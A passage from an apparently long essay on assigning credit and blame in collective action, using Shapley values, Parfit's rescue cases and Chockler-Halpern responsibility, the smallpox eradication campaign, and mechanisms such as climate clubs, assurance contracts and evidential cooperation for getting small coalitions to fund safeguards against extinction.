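### Choosing what to do

Sempere thinks the Shapley value is a better guide than counterfactual credit, both for a coalition deciding what to fund and for a historian dividing the credit afterwards. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a $1,000 project that does 10. Each gets a counterfactual credit of 15 for the joint project but only 10 for a separate one, so counterfactual credit favours the joint project even though the separate projects do 20 units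 of good in total. The Shapley value favours the separate projects, since each person gets 10 for funding one and only 7.5 for the joint project.

Counterfactual reasoning can lead Alice and Bob to the joint project, but the problem arises only when each expects the other to choose it, because neither can then improve the outcome by switching on their own. If Alice instead expects Bob to fund one of the smaller projects, her money does 10 units of good at the other smaller project and none at the joint project.

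Parfit (1984), discussing such cases in *Reasons and Persons*, holds that a person who does the best act available, given what others do, may still not have done what they ought to. In his view, they should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and persuade the group to do so if they can. Alice can follow this advice by telephoning Bob, without calculating a Shapley value.

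Parfit mainly argues against the view that each person's contribution equals their share of the total benefit. In his first rescue mission, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Four people are ready to do so, and a fifth could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five stood on the platform, each one's share would be twenty lives, so on this view the fifth person would do more good by joining. But the four can save the miners without help, so if the fifth person joins, the ten others die and no additional miners are saved.

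In Parfit's second rescue mission, a hundred miners can be saved only if all four available people take part. One of the four could instead save fifty people elsewhere, but then the miners would die and fifty fewer people would survive overall. Leaving would seem to do more good only if each rescuer were credited with a quarter of the hundred lives. Parfit concludes that people should choose the act that leads to the greatest benefit, whoever else helps to produce it.

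By this standard, each of the four rescuers saves a hundred lives, so their credits add up to four hundred. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* defends assigning credit this way. If two of three judges vote for a debater, the debater and those two judges are each counterfactually responsible for the victory. There was still only one victory, but this leads to a contradiction only if someone adds up the credits.

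People add up counterfactual impacts when they compare costs. Sempere imagines that saving a life takes a charity, a researcher, someone to publicise the charity and a donor, each of whom spends $5,000. Each can truthfully say that a life would have been lost without their $5,000. Saving another life will cost $20,000 if all four have to spend the money again, but only the donor's $5,000 if the other three have already done work that covers the next life too.

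Parfit's first mission is also a problem for a simple use of the Shapley value. The five people are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 20, and a fifth person who went by that number would again join the wrong rescue. Similarly, if Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project and can't get the money back, Alice does 15 units of good by completing it and 10 by funding something else. If she used the Shapley values from the original example, she would still fund something else.

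The remedy is to treat a decision that someone has already made as part of the circumstances. Alice is then the only person with a choice left, and the Shapley value of a single party equals its counterfactual credit. The forum post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls Shapley values the "indisputably correct" way to think about cooperation. It is right that careless counterfactual reasoning can lead people to overcount or undercount their own contribution, but careless use of Shapley values can do the same.

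Contributors often can't tell which of the others' decisions are settled. *Economic Design for Effective Altruism* (Peters 2017) describes donors who agree on the best charity but disagree about the second best. Each would like the others to fill the best charity's budget, so they wait until the end of the year to see who gives. Two donors with a dollar each may both give to a charity that can use only one dollar, or neither may give. A small coalition that treats a large country's safety budget as fixed can make a similar mistake, because the large country may be planning to spend less if others contribute.

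### Blame when several parties hold back

Counterfactual reasoning is least satisfactory when several parties each do enough to cause a disaster. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made any difference, given what the other did, so by counterfactual reasoning neither is to blame for the killing.

Parfit replies that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this restriction, the group could include the dancer Fred Astaire, since the man would also have lived if the two killers and Astaire had all acted differently.

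He applies similar reasoning to doing good, but adds that nobody has a moral reason to join a group they believe is already large enough. A small coalition with good reason to think that others have fully paid for a safeguard would therefore do nothing wrong by staying out, although the principle of fair play might still require it to share the cost. A coalition that merely hopes others will pay doesn't have this excuse.

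Philosophers dispute whether Parfit's view is consistent. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Eggleston argues that Parfit treats mere participation as morally important, which conflicts with his reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view. Jackson denies that people who judge acts by their consequences are mistaken to look only at the effects of single acts. The dispute matters in practice because each state that fails to help prevent an extinction can point out that the others failed too.

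Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure responsibility in such cases. A party's degree of responsibility is

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the outcome depend on that party. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6.

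Suppose now that the asteroid mission fails and the loss is 100. The three measures assign the blame as follows.

| Who stays out | Counterfactual blame | Shapley blame | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 each | 50 each | 1 each |
| Large country | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| All three | 0 each | 66.7 for the large country, 16.7 each for A and B | 1/2 each |

When all three stay out, each has a counterfactual blame of zero, because none could have saved the mission alone. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each one half, because one other party would have had to join before its choice mattered. The Shapley value distinguishes the only country with a spacecraft from the two that could have replaced each other, but Chockler and Halpern's measure doesn't.

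Their measure also assigns each party less responsibility when many parties fail. Suppose a safeguard needs 100 of the world's 200 states. If 99 take part, each of the other 101 has a responsibility of 1 for the failure. If none takes part, each has a responsibility of only 1/100. A state that expects others to stay out could use this to excuse itself, and the excuse gets stronger as more states stay out.

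Chockler and Halpern define a party's blame as the responsibility it should have expected to bear, given what it believed before it acted. In one of their examples, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none, but all ten have a blame of 1/10.

This definition suits extinction because it can apply before the catastrophe, while there are still people to assign blame. Suppose a coalition refuses to help pay for a safeguard. It thinks there is a 70% chance that others will fund it fully, a 10% chance that only its own contribution will be missing, and a 20% chance that four other contributions of the same size will be missing too. Its degree of blame is

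(0.7 × 0) + (0.1 × 1) + (0.2 × 1/5) = 0.14.

The blame is 0.14 even if the others turn out to pay, since it depends on what the coalition believed when it refused.

A coalition could lower its blame by believing the danger is imaginary. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Judged by the doctor's own beliefs, the blame for a patient's death is zero, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known. The same argument would apply to a government that ignored its own scientists.

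They say they aren't measuring moral responsibility, because their measure leaves out people's intentions and alternatives. President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they write, but judging his decision morally requires looking at what else he could have done. The measure also ignores the cost of helping. A poor country and a rich one would have the same degree of responsibility for refusing to run a tracking station, even if the poor country could barely afford to.

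Chockler and Halpern's measure seems to match how people assign responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted people's judgements of individual players better than either simple counterfactual reasoning or a rule based on how far each player's count was from the right number.

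What people regard as normal also affects their judgements. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), a later restatement of the theory, adjusts the definition of a cause to account for this. If small countries rarely pay for global safeguards, people may not see a small country's refusal as a cause of failure, and may blame only the large country that was expected to act.

Sempere applies the Shapley value to harm. Suppose ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early AI language model, and one release is enough to cause all the damage. Each person's counterfactual blame is zero, because the other nine would have released it anyway, but each person's Shapley blame is a tenth of the damage. An AI developer who argues that a rival would have built the same dangerous system is using the counterfactual measure. The developer might be right that stopping alone wouldn't prevent the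 harm, but that doesn't determine who should bear the blame if they all continue.

### Who deserves the credit for ending smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is a useful test of these measures because its success was plain to see, although the disease did not threaten humanity's survival. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, after a two-year search for further cases. The campaign's funding is also fairly well documented. According to the Center for Global Development, an American research institute, the campaign cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. Donors gave $98 million in total, and the countries where the disease was endemic spent $200 million.

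*The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* estimates that eradication avoids 1.5 million deaths a year in developing countries and is worth about $1,070 million a year to the world. It estimates that rich countries save about $350 million a year on vaccination alone.

If the donors were mainly rich countries, they paid about 33% of the cost and received about 33% of the financial benefit, so by the proportional measure they were hardly cheap-riding. Their share of the cost was much larger than their share of the lives saved, because almost everyone eradication saved lived in developing countries.

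The donors could have paid far more and still profited. Rich countries save enough on vaccination to cover the donors' $98 million in less than four months. The United States, which the Center for Global Development calls the campaign's largest donor, saves as much as it gave every 26 days. It could have given fourteen times as much and recovered the money within a year.

Despite this, the campaign was short of money throughout. Barrett writes in *Global Disease Eradication* that the World Health Organization's members approved the first budget by only two votes, and that all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the first seven years. Most of the $98 million must therefore have come later or in other forms. He put the benefits of eradication at about 90 times the cost. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts them at more than 400 times the cost. In that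 paper, Barrett finds it puzzling that financing was so difficult, because in theory free-riding should not have threatened either eradication or aid to countries that couldn't manage it alone.

*Smallpox and Global Governance*, which summarises his argument, blames the small contributions on free-riding among the rich donors. Donors may also have doubted that eradication was possible, since an earlier campaign against malaria had failed. But doubt can't be the whole explanation, because contributions stayed small even after health workers had shown that eradication was feasible.

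The endemic countries' $200 million can also be read in two ways. D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, wrote in a passage quoted in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* that these countries had borne the burden but, with few exceptions, spent little more than they were already spending to control smallpox. They therefore paid two thirds of the total cost but perhaps only a small part of the additional cost. Henderson also found many idle health workers and facilities, which the campaign put to use with fairly little outside help, though that help may have been decisive.

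Five countries still had endemic smallpox in 1973, and eradication would have failed if any one of them had not eliminated the disease. Each therefore has full counterfactual credit for the final stage. If only these five count as parties, each has a Shapley value of one fifth, regardless of how hard its task was.

The credit due to the United States depends on what other donors would have done without it. Several rich countries could have afforded its contribution, and American money made little difference if one of them would have stepped in. If none would have, the campaign might have failed, and the United States deserves full counterfactual credit. Barrett quotes Henderson's judgement that the campaign succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins", which supports giving a lot of credit to everyone who took part, including Henderson.

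Credit also depends on how far back one looks. Edward Jenner, who showed that vaccination could protect people from smallpox, wrote in 1801 that it would clearly make the annihilation of the disease possible (Miller, Barrett and Henderson, *Control and Eradication*). If he counts as a sixth indispensable party, each of the five countries' shares falls from a fifth to a sixth. But someone else would probably have developed a vaccine by 1967, in which case his counterfactual credit for the campaign is close to zero.

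Later accounts often draw a political lesson from the campaign. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* presents it as an example of rival world powers finding common ground, and emphasises the role of international organisations. Both mattered, but if credit were divided by how much each party spent, the endemic countries would come first, and if it were divided by whose effort was indispensable, every country that had to eliminate the disease would share it equally.

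## Arrangements that could make small coalitions contribute

The smallpox campaign was short of money even though eradication repaid its donors many times over. Nothing obliged a rich country to pay, and each could hope that another would. States usually try to solve this kind of problem with a treaty, but no court can force a country to sign one or stay in it.

### Why treaties stay small

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that treaties can do little when many countries share a problem and no outside body enforces the terms. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, sets out the reasoning for identical countries. With 100 countries and the units set to 1, each country's payoff is

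Q − q²/2,

where Q is the total effort of all countries and q is the country's own effort. For a country acting alone, another unit of effort brings a benefit of 1 and costs q, so it stops at q = 1. Countries that sign a treaty choose the effort that is best for all of them together. If k countries sign, another unit is worth k to the group, so each member supplies k units.

Each member then gets 100 − k + k²/2. If one of them leaves, it cuts its own effort to 1, and the remaining members cut theirs to k − 1 each. The country that left now gets 100 − k + (k − 1)² + 1/2, so by leaving it has gained

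(k − 1)(k − 3)/2.

A member therefore gains by leaving unless (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, so at most three countries stay. The third is indifferent between staying and leaving.

| Members | Total effort | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider | Gain to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | 99.5 | – |
| 3 | 106 | 101.5 | 105.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 190 | 140 | 189.5 | 31.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | – | 4,801.5 |

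The stable treaty raises total effort by 6%, while full cooperation would multiply it by a hundred. Larger treaties fall apart because the remaining members do little to punish a country that leaves. When one of ten members leaves, the other nine each cut their effort from 10 to 9. The country that left loses 18 units of benefit, half of them because it cut its own effort, but saves 49.5 in costs.

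Other assumptions about costs and benefits change how many countries sign. FAO reports results ranging from none to all, but when there are many countries, most sign only if the treaty adds very little to what they would do anyway. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that cooperation can fail among three countries on one problem and succeed among 200 on another.

Small countries contribute even less in a model where countries differ only in population. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) shows that at most two countries then form a coalition, always including the largest. If the largest has more than twice the population of the second largest, it acts alone.

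Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, find that charging countries for leaving a treaty can enlarge the stable coalition. In their example with 100 countries, a charge of 31.5 would keep ten members in. But it wouldn't give a country a reason to join, because a country outside a treaty of nine would get 171.5 by staying out and only 140 by becoming the tenth member.

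Grabisch and colleagues also describe an older approach, which assumes that the whole treaty collapses if any country leaves. No country would then leave a treaty of 100, since its payoff would drop from 5,000 to 99.5. But if one did leave, the other 99 would get 4,901.5 each by continuing without it. They would have to give up nearly all of this to carry out the threat to end the treaty.

### Penalties for staying out

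*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a more credible punishment. Club members would set a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. Countries outside the club can't be excluded from the benefits of a stable climate, but they would have to pay more to export to its members.

His example is the United States deciding whether to join a club of rich countries with a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, it would gain $7.0bn a year by staying out and lose $1.2bn by joining. With a 4% tariff on outsiders, it would lose $8.6bn by staying out and gain $35.5bn by joining. Much of the incentive to join is the $36.7bn it would gain by levying the tariff on the remaining outsiders. That gain disappears if every country joins, but being the last outsider would be costly because every trading partner would charge the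 tariff.

Nordhaus simulated 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff for 15 regions of the world. No region joined when the tariff was zero. At a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff secured all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even when the tariff was 10%. With medium tariffs, the average carbon price worldwide was lower when the club's carbon price was $100 than when it was $50, because so few regions joined.

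The regions that stayed out most often were not those with the least to gain from a stable climate. South Africa joined in 45% of the cases with a tariff and India in 53%, compared with 88% for Canada. Nordhaus attributes such differences mainly to how much carbon a region's economy emits and how much it trades. India gained in every case he examined, because climate change would damage it heavily.

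He assumed that outsiders wouldn't retaliate with tariffs of their own. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, allow retaliation and still find that a club would work. A club started by the European Union and the United States could attract every country at a carbon price of up to $53 and cut global emissions by 18.6%. If China were also a founder, the price could rise to $89 and the cut to 28.0%, about two thirds of what the best worldwide policy would achieve. Taxing the carbon in imports without using the tax as a threat would achieve only 3.4% of what that policy would, partly because a foreign company is taxed on its industry's average emissions and so can't lower its tax by reducing its own.

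All these figures come from models, and nobody has tested a full climate club in practice. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) still proposes one, designed to comply with existing trade law.

Some evidence also suggests that free-riding isn't the main obstacle to climate policy. If each country considered only its own benefit, its carbon price should be proportional to its population, so the American price should be about 33 times the Swedish one. In the data Schmidt and colleagues used, the average price in 2020 was $0.73 per ton in the United States and $67.40 in Sweden. They found no significant relation between population and carbon price across 195 countries. They also found none among the countries that had a carbon price when they controlled for income, governance and expected climate damage.

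They suggest that lobbying, fears about competitiveness and weak public support may matter more. If they are right, a tariff on outsiders might still change what governments do, but it would not remove the domestic opposition. The test is limited because governments can also cut emissions through regulation or subsidies. Chen and Zeckhauser also did find a weak relation between the size of an economy and its climate pledge.

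A club against extinction would need some other benefit to withhold, such as trade in laboratory equipment or access to advanced computer chips. It would also need a measure of effort as clear as a carbon price. 80,000 Hours' *Improving incentives and governance for global public goods* points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has neither strong enforcement nor enough money. A trade penalty works on states and companies that have trade to lose, but it would hardly affect a group of donors or a moral movement.

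### Letting small countries pay less

Chen and Zeckhauser object that a uniform carbon price ignores the bargaining power of small countries, which can often do better by letting large ones act. They propose starting from what each country would do without an agreement and sharing only the gains from doing more. They call the result the Cheap-Riding Efficient Equilibrium.

In their example of two countries, one of them four times the size of the other, a division of the cost by benefit left the small country worse off than no agreement at all. Their own arrangement leaves both better off:

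| Arrangement | Large country's effort | Small country's effort | Large country's payoff | Small country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1.372 | 0.086 | −0.375 | 0.347 |
| Cost divided by benefit | 1.414 | 0.354 | 0.279 | 0.070 |
| Cheap-Riding Efficient Equilibrium | 1.623 | 0.209 | −0.213 | 0.431 |

This version uses the Nash solution, a standard bargaining rule that maximises the product of the two countries' gains over the first row. In another version, each country states how much extra effort it wants at a given share of the extra cost, and the shares adjust until both want the same amount. The two versions give almost the same result in the example.

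The small country more than doubles its effort, but it still supplies only 11% of the total while receiving a fifth of the benefit, so it partly free-rides with the large country's consent. Even so, total effort is higher, at 1.832, than the 1.768 reached when the countries share the cost in proportion to benefit.

The arrangement does not minimize the cost of the effort. Under the example's cost formulas, the last unit of effort costs the large country about 3.2 and the small one about 1.7, so both could gain if the large country paid the small one to do more. Chen and Zeckhauser leave out such payments because they think voters would not accept large transfers to other countries. But in the simulations in *Side payments*, one or two large emitters could build a club covering much of the world's emissions by paying others to join, if the benefits of cutting emissions are at least about three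 times the costs. The payments would total tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Chen and Zeckhauser's proposal also depends on everyone taking part. If any country refuses, all of them go back to what they would have done without an agreement. With two countries this happens naturally, but with 190 the threat of total collapse is hard to believe, as it was in the treaty of 100. If one tiny country refused, the rest would have good reason to go ahead without it.

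A club can also require less of reluctant countries without exempting them. In *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024), second-tier countries must set their carbon price at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. This gives each first-tier country an extra reason to raise its own price, because the second tier must then raise its price too. In the model, with the United States and the European Union as the first tier, the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination.

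### Contracts that depend on other people signing

People who care about survival could also make an assurance contract, which is a promise to pay that binds only if enough others make the same promise. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, because one refusal cancels it, but one person's mistake can cancel it too. If each of 1,000 people is independently 99.9% likely to sign, the chance that all of them do is 37%. If each is 99% likely to sign, that chance falls to about one in 23,000.

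A lower threshold allows for a few refusals but brings back the reason to free-ride. Forethought works through a case with 1,000 people, each of whom values a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. Each can promise to pay $1, and the promises bind if at least 900 people sign. The $900 that the contract raises is then worth $9 to each person, whether or not they signed. (Money from any extra signers is wasted, to keep the calculation simple.)

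A signature gains its owner $8 if exactly 899 others sign, since the contract would otherwise fail. It costs $1 if 900 or more others sign, since the contract would have succeeded anyway. A person is indifferent when

8 × P(exactly 899 others sign) = P(900 or more others sign).

In the equilibrium where everyone signs with the same probability, that probability is about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs. Forethought doesn't discuss a third possibility, in which exactly 900 particular people sign and the other 100 know they aren't needed. Each of the 900 would then be pivotal and would want to sign. But someone would have to choose them, and the contract would again fail if one of them made a mistake.

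Among 100 million people, a contract's chance of success depends heavily on how much each person values the good. If each person values a dollar spent on it at a tenth of a cent, a contract with a 90% threshold succeeds 99% of the time. If each values that dollar at a thousandth of a cent, the contract almost never succeeds, even though success would still bring each signer $900 of benefit for $1. Forethought puts the chance of success in this second case at 0.001%, but its own equation gives about 0.1%.

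The contract fails because one signature among so many is very unlikely to decide whether it takes effect. At best, a signature has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of completing the required number, so it is worth about 12 cents to the signer. People will risk a dollar for that only if they expect the contract to fail and so expect to keep the dollar.

The contract is much more likely to succeed in a smaller group. In a group of ten with a threshold of nine and the same benefit of $9 for each $1 paid, each member signs with a probability of 98.6%, and the contract succeeds 99% of the time. This favours contracts between governments or large organisations over contracts between individuals. It also suggests that small coalitions would benefit from negotiating as a bloc, because a bloc is more likely to be pivotal than any of its members.

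A dominant assurance contract also pays everyone who signed a small amount if the contract fails. Forethought expects this to help only slightly, because people can still hope the contract will succeed without their money. In the case with 1,000 people, a payment of ten cents would raise the chance of success from about a third to roughly 40%. Someone would have to be ready to pay about $90, a tenth of the contract's fundraising target.

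Forethought also cites a proof by the economists Saijo and Yamato (2010) that certain kinds of voluntary scheme in which people decide once cannot guarantee that everyone will contribute to a good from which nobody can be excluded. The proof leaves open whether people could do better over several rounds in which they see who has already contributed.

Better technology might make free-riding worse. Suppose someone can identify exactly who wants a good and designs contracts that include only those people. A person who expects such a contract could then benefit by modifying their own mind so that they no longer want the good. The designer would leave them out, and the others would pay for the good that this person used to value. Everyone has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, nobody will be left to sign the contract.

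The designer could respond by promising in advance to include anyone who has ever wanted the good. Forethought worries that this would start a race in which designers and potential contributors each try to commit first. Nobody can yet edit their values at will, but a government can do something similar by never asking its scientists how large a risk is.

### Norms, matching money and taxes

Sometimes people contribute because their community expects it. Christiano (2020), in *Distributed public goods provision*, proposes a norm that people give 100 times what they would gain if the good received 1% more funding. For a safeguard that costs $20bn, 1% more funding is $200 million. If the world would gain exactly $200 million from that extra funding, and one country would receive 5% of the gain, the country would gain $10 million and its contribution under the norm would be $1bn. This is 5% of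 the cost, which matches the country's share of the benefit.

The norm also leads to the right total. If everyone follows it, their payments add up to the cost of the safeguard only when another dollar of funding is worth exactly a dollar to the group as a whole. But the norm doesn't make a selfish coalition follow it. Forethought expects social pressure to work mainly in communities of hundreds or thousands of people. It also says that norms can set the wrong amounts and are hard to renegotiate.

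Quadratic funding changes donors' incentives by topping up their gifts to a public good from a fund, so that the total equals the square of the sum of the gifts' square roots. A single donor gets no top-up, but if 100 people give $1 each, the good receives (100 × √1)² = $10,000. An extra cent from one of them would add about $1, so each donor has a reason to consider the good's value to the whole group.

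The donors in this example provide $100, so someone else has to supply the other $9,900. Forethought doubts that anyone but a government with the power to tax could do so. The formula also rewards deception, because a single donor with $100 could pose as 100 donors with $1 each and collect the same $9,900.

Forethought prefers a tax to voluntary schemes because a tax doesn't depend on each person hoping that their own contribution will be decisive. In the earlier example of a $20bn project funded by a tax of $2.50 a head, nobody could avoid paying by waiting for others to pay.

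The usual objection to a tax is that it also charges people who don't want the good. If a tenth of the world placed no value on the project, they would pay $2bn for nothing, and a majority could use the same power to fund projects that the minority considers harmful. Charging people according to what they say they want would avoid this, but they could then save money by lying. The objection is weaker for survival than for most public goods, because nearly everyone wants to stay alive, but it is stronger for spending on the distant future, which some taxpayers sincerely don't care about.

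Taxation also works only within states. A state can use it to combine millions of small coalitions into one large one, but there is no world government to do the same for states. Forethought suggests keeping the number of governments fairly small for this reason. A single world government would reduce free-riding further, but at the risk that Bostrom warned of.

### Rewards that come after success

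A reward for successful work could attract coalitions that would otherwise gain too little from the work to take it on. With retroactive funding, a funder promises to pay for projects after they prove valuable. Impact certificates make such a promise tradable. The people who do the work sell investors a claim to the credit for it, and the investors hope a funder will pay more for the claim once the results are known.

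Once people are safe, they have little selfish reason to pay for the work that saved them. They might pay to encourage work on the next danger, but not if they believe the last great danger has passed. A coalition that foresees this won't rely on their gratitude, so a promise of payment has to be binding before the work begins. For example, the funder could place the money with a trustee in advance.

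A coalition might be able to lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% at a cost of $5bn, but gain only $2bn itself. A reward would have to cover the remaining $3bn. Because a reward is worth nothing after extinction, and humanity has a 91% chance of surviving if the work goes ahead, the coalition needs a promise of at least $3.3bn. If it thinks the funder has only a 50% chance of paying, it needs $6.6bn.

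These sums assume that the funder pays for the work itself. A prize that the coalition receives if humanity survives would have to be about $300bn, because the work raises the chance of winning it by only one percentage point. But paying for the work requires someone to judge whether it was useful, and survival is poor evidence of that. Agreeing early on what counts as useful work would avoid some disputes.

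Rewards for success can also encourage reckless projects. Suppose an experiment has an even chance of doing $10bn of good or $10bn of harm, so on average it is worth nothing. If a funder pays investors $10bn after a success and they owe nothing after a failure, they can expect $5bn on average. The problem is worst for an experiment that could kill everyone, since nobody would be left to penalise the investors. To avoid this, a funder would have to subtract the harm a project risked from the reward, even when the project went well.

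Someone must also fund the reward, and the free-rider problem returns because every country would like the others to pay into the trustee's account. Retroactive funding moves the risk of failure from the funder to the investors and may help funders find good projects, but it does not make a country that receives 1% of the benefit any more willing to pay.

### One's own choice as evidence

Forethought is more hopeful about a form of cooperation that needs no contract or tax. If a person makes decisions the way many others do, their own choice is evidence of what the others will choose.

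Imagine 1,000 similar donors, for each of whom every $1 gift is worth one cent, whoever makes it. A donor who looks only at what their own gift causes sees one cent of benefit for a dollar and keeps the money. But suppose that deciding to give would make the donor more confident, by r, that each of the other 999 will give. The good news that comes with the decision is then worth

$0.01 × (1 + 999r),

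which is more than $1 if r is above about ten percentage points. On this reasoning, a donor can't expect to free-ride, because keeping the money is evidence that the others will keep theirs.

The full proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds, extends the idea to civilisations so far away that no signal could pass between them and Earth. Forethought argues that there may be enormous numbers of them. The effect depends on how many of the correlated agents share a person's moral aim, compared with how many share their private aims. If a million agents share the moral aim and 100 share the private ones, a dollar's worth of the moral aim effectively becomes 10,000 times cheaper. Someone who values it at more than a ten-thousandth of their private spending should then pay for it. This could apply even to a dictator who has nobody on Earth to cooperate with.

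The argument relies on evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory, its main rival, counts only what an act brings about. On that view, this donor's choice does not affect whether the other donors give, so the dollar still buys one cent of benefit. Critics of the evidential theory use cases where an act is bad news but harmless. If a gene causes both a disease and a liking for chewing gum, chewing gum is evidence of the disease, but giving it up does not prevent the disease.

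Some defenders of the theory reply that people who notice they like gum have already learned the bad news, so they learn nothing more from chewing it. This reply may defend the theory against the example, but it could also weaken the argument for cooperation, because a donor who already knows how generous they feel may learn little about other people from the final decision to give.

Even those who accept the evidential theory have to assume that the correlation holds between agents with different aims. A generous person's choice may be strong evidence of what other generous people will choose, but almost no evidence of what selfish people will choose. Forethought's writers disagree about how often agents reason alike but want different things, and therefore about how much the argument can achieve. The argument also requires that the distant civilisations exist and that the person deciding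 cares what happens in them. A safeguard built in another galaxy doesn't protect people on Earth, so people who care only about their own survival have no reason to take part.

The argument also weakens for coalitions on Earth when they can see one another's choices. A small country that already knows ninety others have contributed nothing can't treat its own contribution as evidence that they did contribute. Its choice can be evidence only of what the others will do next, and they will probably decide after seeing whether it contributed.
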